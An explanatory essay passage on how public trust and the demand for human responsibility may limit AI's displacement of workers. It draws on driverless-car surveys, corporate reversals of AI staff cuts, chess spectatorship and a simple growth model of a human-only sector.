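Passengers in a driverless car are a better test of trust than chatbot users, because they can't check the car's driving before depending on it. Most people say they would be uncomfortable as passengers. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that the share who would be uncomfortable was highest in Britain, at 73%. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports that the share in the same survey was 63% in the United States and 44% in Singapore.

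These fears have not faded as self-driving cars have spread. In a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, six in ten American drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13% said they would trust one (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis between 2019 and 2025 (*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*).

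Waymo nevertheless keeps finding passengers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 357,000 a week. A taxi company can grow for years by serving the minority willing to ride, so the average person's fear is a poor guide to early sales, though it becomes more useful once the company has to win over everyone else.

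People who have ridden in self-driving cars are much more comfortable with them. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. About 72% of those who had ridden in a self-driving car would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. Braver people probably tried the cars first, which would explain part of this gap. Cox Automotive partly avoided this problem by asking riders whether their view had changed. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% had a higher opinion of self-driving cars after a ride.

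It's less clear how many people have had such a ride. Batur and Pendyala put it at 7% of adults, while Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* gives 18% from the Cox survey. Both look too high. Seven percent of American adults is more than 18 million people, and 18% is about 48 million. Waymo, by far the largest operator, provided about 14 million rides in 2025, many to regular customers. Some respondents may have counted cars that only assist a driver. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* found only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used such a service.

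Even so, Waymo's cars may already be taking work from human drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes data showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. Other changes in the city could have contributed, and the data don't show what would have happened without Waymo.

### Companies that went back to people

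Some companies have replaced staff with AI and then changed their minds. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then apologised and reversed the cuts when the staff union said calls were increasing. McDonald's ended a trial of automated ordering at more than 100 drive-throughs in 2024, after customers had posted videos of absurd mistakes.

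Most of these reversals seem to have come from poor service. Customers who wanted the right burger or a solution to a payment problem might have been satisfied with a better machine. Klarna also kept its chatbot, and said later in 2025 that it was doing the work of more than 800 agents. Journalists are more likely to write about a reversal than about a company that replaced its call centre without trouble, so a list of cases can't show how common reversals are.

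### When someone has to answer for the work

Employers may keep a person in a job even if no customer cares who does it. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, distinguish three sources of value in human work. A therapist offers the attention of someone who has chosen to give it. A potter's customers value knowing that a person made the bowl. A doctor, lawyer or engineer takes responsibility for the result and can lose her licence for carelessness.

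But responsibility doesn't always require a person to do the work. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the company responsible, as it would have for a mistake on an ordinary web page. A company that can pay for its machine's mistakes, or insure against them, may decide it doesn't need an employee to take the blame.

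Licensing rules are stricter because they require a particular kind of person. Lawyers must answer for what they file in court, and in 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. McGurk and Khachaturov argue that such rules guarantee a minimum of professional work for people, even where economics would not.

A rule that requires only a signature still allows a lot of automation. If a doctor needs 20 minutes to handle a case herself and two minutes to check a machine's work, she can approve ten times as many cases. The number she can approve depends on how long a proper check takes. Employers will be tempted to shorten the check until the doctor is approving work she hasn't properly examined, which protects the company more than the patient.

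Legislators can also raise or lower the minimum human involvement required. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews some prescriptions without a doctor's approval, once doctors have reviewed an initial batch. Good results in Utah would make it harder for other states to justify requiring a doctor, while a serious mistake would make it easier.

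### Why people still watch human chess

Chess is the best-known example of human work that kept its audience after machines surpassed it. No human player could now expect to win a match against the free programs that run on a phone. Yet the 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, and Chess.com says it has more than 200 million members. Few people watch the tournaments between computer programs, though the standard of play is much higher.

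Chess spectators want to see a person struggle, take risks and crack under pressure. Engines have arguably made this easier to enjoy, because a bar at the side of the screen shows beginners who is winning. They have also made it essential to verify that players choose their own moves. A game is worthless to the audience if a player secretly consults an engine, even though her moves improve, so organisers search players, and websites ban cheats.

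However, chess audiences have always paid to watch people compete, much as people watch sprinters although cars are faster, whereas a client who hires an accountant pays for a correct tax return. McGurk and Khachaturov suggest asking whether a particular person's judgment, attention or responsibility is part of what the customer is buying. The answer is clearly yes for chess, probably yes for therapy, and no for most office work.

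Chess also supports few careers. Only a small number of players earn a good living from prizes, and the rest mostly teach, write, stream or have other jobs. The same few players can satisfy an audience of millions.

### How large could a human-only sector be?

Economists disagree about how far such work could spread. If customers spend more on human service, as Imas expects, displaced workers could move into those jobs. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has used the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people might reserve for humans even after machines can do it. He doubts that there would be enough of these jobs to sustain today's labour market.

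McGurk and Khachaturov expect human work to sell at high prices but provide few people with a living. They also admit that the main historical precedent is unfavourable. When factories began to make the same goods as skilled artisans, most artisans earned less instead of gaining a premium for handmade work, and many lost their trades.

Employment figures give a rough upper estimate of the share of work where customers want a person. Health care, education, hotels and restaurants employ about a third of American workers, and customers in these sectors often meet the person who serves them. The actual share must be smaller, because these sectors also include work such as billing, laundry and stocktaking, for which nobody is likely to insist on a human. The share could grow if people with more money and free time bought more lessons, care and live entertainment.

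Even a modest human sector could slow the growth of the whole economy. In the 1960s William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did when the composer wrote it. Musicians' wages must still keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI, where it leads to the same kind of limit as the weak-link argument.

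The effect depends on what people spend. If the human sector accounts for a share $s$ of spending, the economy's growth rate is roughly

$$g = s\,g_h + (1-s)\,g_m$$

where $g_h$ and $g_m$ are the growth rates of human and machine output. Suppose that human output stays constant and machine output grows by 30% a year. With a fifth of spending on human work, the economy grows by 24% a year. But as machine-made goods become cheaper, people may spend a growing share of their income on human work, and once that share reaches four-fifths, growth is down to 6%.

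On the middle assumption in the earlier bottleneck calculation (σ = 0.5), the human share rises from one-fifth to four-fifths only after machine output has grown sixteenfold. If machine output grows 30% a year, that takes about 11 years, and by then total output has quadrupled. A sector like this could therefore eventually slow growth without preventing a transformation comparable to the industrial revolution.

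In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo is more confident that human work won't hold growth back. He expects machines to take over every task that growth depends on, leaving people with supplementary work and a share of income that shrinks towards zero. His conclusion assumes that machines will be both able and allowed to do all of those tasks.

Companies may find it harder to get legal permission to deploy AI than to find customers for it, so the surveys matter more than the sales figures suggest. People who fear driverless cars can't stop others from riding in them, but they can vote for a politician who promises to ban them. In Pew's February survey, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly.
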